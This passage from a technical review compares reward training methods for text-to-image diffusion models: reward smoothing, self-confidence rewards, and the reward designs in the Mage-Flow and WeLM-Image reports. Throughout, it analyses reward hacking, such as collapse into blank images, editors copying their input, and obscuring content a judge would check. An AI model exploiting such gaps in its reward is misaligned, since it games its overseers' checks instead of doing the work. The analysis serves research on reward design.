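Plain AlignProp raised the reward while PickScore fell, a warning sign of reward hacking. With smoothing, all three scores rose. But the reward also rose much further than it did without smoothing, so smoothing may help partly by making training more effective. On Stable Diffusion 3, the differences were small, with PickScore at 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ReFL and 22.41 after smoothed ReFL.

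The held-out metrics are preference rewards, which may share HPS's biases. Seventeen people also compared pictures, but Kim and Sim consider that study too small for definite conclusions. Their evidence for the underlying idea comes from one training run, in which PickScore and ImageReward fell as the reward became more sensitive to small changes (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Longer training alone could explain both the rising sensitivity and the falling scores.

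Smoothing also does not reliably keep the generator near its starting point. With smoothing, the Fréchet distance between its pictures and the base model's fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for another method, DRTune. The more serious limit for narrow rewards is that smoothing needs a gradient, which OCR and GenEval scores lack. Smoothing also targets fragile gains, which disappear after a tiny change. An unrequested person or oversaturated colours can keep a high score after such a change, because the reward model gives higher scores to these plainly visible features.

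### The generator's own confidence

The reward can also come from the generator itself. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho add known noise to a finished image and test how accurately the generator estimates that noise. The network computes a direction, u, and subtracting u from the image gives the noise estimate. The reward is −log of the estimate's mean squared error, averaged over several noise levels and eight noise patterns. An error of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and an error of 0.4 gives 0.92.

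A network trained on a vast number of captioned images should find it easier to separate noise from a picture when the picture is realistic and fits its prompt. To test this, Kim and Cho made pictures in three ways of increasing quality. Average confidence was 0.31 with 10 denoising steps, 0.52 with 10 steps and classifier-free guidance, and 0.98 with 20 steps and guidance.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, both from the start and after Flow-GRPO had already trained it on another reward.

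| Version | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.61 | 22.34 | 0.84 |
| Base model, then confidence | 0.71 | 0.67 | 22.41 | 0.87 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.65 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Trained on GenEval, then confidence | 0.92 | 0.71 | 22.50 | 1.06 |
| Trained on OCR | 0.67 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Trained on OCR, then confidence | 0.72 | 0.89 | 22.45 | 0.97 |
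| Trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.26 |
| Trained on PickScore, then confidence | 0.77 | 0.70 | 22.73 | 1.07 |

For the two narrow rewards, the extra confidence stage removed about a tenth of the original gain and slightly improved most of the other scores. The changes were larger after training on PickScore, which had pushed the GenEval score below the base model's. The confidence stage raised GenEval to 0.77, but it also removed two thirds of the PickScore gain, although Kim and Cho describe the loss on the original reward as mild. Some of the GenEval improvement may therefore come from undoing the earlier training, but not all of it, because 0.77 is higher than either the base model or confidence training alone achieved.

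Forty people, who gave about 3,600 responses, preferred images from the confidence-trained base model to those from the original model for both realism and match with the prompt. The study did not cover generators first trained on another reward, where most of the hacking would be.

The confidence reward can also be exploited, because any variation in a blank picture must be noise, which makes the noise easy to identify. Training collapsed into blank or textureless pictures when Kim and Cho used more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, or drew the training pictures without guidance. They prevent this with careful settings, but the reward still favours blank pictures. It also can't target a particular skill, such as drawing hands with five fingers, and the generator may be quite confident about an error it often makes.

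### What recent models use

Developers of released models mostly combine several kinds of score, although Lance relied on OCR for its reward stage. *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft's report on a compact generator released in July, describes about 20,000 training prompts. OCR software scores the images for 10,000 text-rendering prompts. A language model that accepts images scores the rest using rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. The rubrics for 6,000 prompts break the request into questions about things like counts, attributes and positions, while those for the other 4,000 cover aesthetic qualities such as lighting and composition.

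*Mage-Flow*, like PromptRL, sends each prompt to one evaluator and never adds the scores. The first 140 training steps use the three prompt groups equally. In the last 60, text prompts make up four sevenths of the mixture, and the text becomes longer and harder. *Mage-Flow* states that keeping the other prompts "prevents over-specialization to OCR". That is plausible, but the account of this training stage includes no run on text prompts alone. For text prompts, no score checks the scene around a sign.

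*WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes four reward models that score match with the prompt, aesthetics, text and naturalness. The program normalises each score within the group of pictures for a prompt, then combines the scores using weights that depend on the kind of prompt. Text counts for more in posters, while aesthetics and a detector for deformed shapes count for more in portraits. A picture with perfect lettering can therefore lose points for its scene, unlike in *Mage-Flow*.

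Before training, a program turns the prompt into a fixed rubric of criteria that a viewer could check. It writes the rubric without seeing any generated picture and applies it to every attempt, so the standard can't shift to suit a particular picture. Each criterion gets a separate verdict, which shows which requirement failed. But the rubric misses any flaw that its criteria don't cover. For example, a picture with an added person could pass unless a criterion rules that out.

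Other parts of the *WeLM-Image* reward address known exploits. If a prompt is unsuited to visible text, the reward deducts points for any lettering. This would penalise a generator that writes a number instead of drawing that many animals. A dedicated model checks for missing strokes and malformed letters, much as TextPecker does.

The two reports differ most in how they reward editing. *Mage-Flow* averages four marks, for following the instruction, preserving the rest, plausibility and text quality. If a judge gave an unchanged photograph 0 for the first and 1 for the others, it would score 0.75, more than a clumsy edit with 0.6 on everything. *WeLM-Image* multiplies instead:

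instruction × (0.4 + 0.4 × consistency + 0.2 × quality)

The unchanged photograph then scores 0 and the clumsy edit 0.46. *Mage-Flow*'s editor does not seem to have learned to copy its input. A faster version of it scored about 8.3 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench, far above the editor that had learned to copy. The *WeLM-Image* formula has a different gap, because it gives no penalty for a criterion that the judge cannot assess. An editor could avoid a penalty by obscuring what the judge was supposed to check, just as a generator could by hiding hands.

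Kim and Cho score the same generator on several unrewarded qualities before and after reward training. Neither recipe comes with this kind of evidence. *WeLM-Image*'s main tables compare the finished model with other generators on broad tests, where it does well. Those results reflect its data, architecture and several training stages together, so the model could still outscore a weaker rival on a quality that the rewards damaged.
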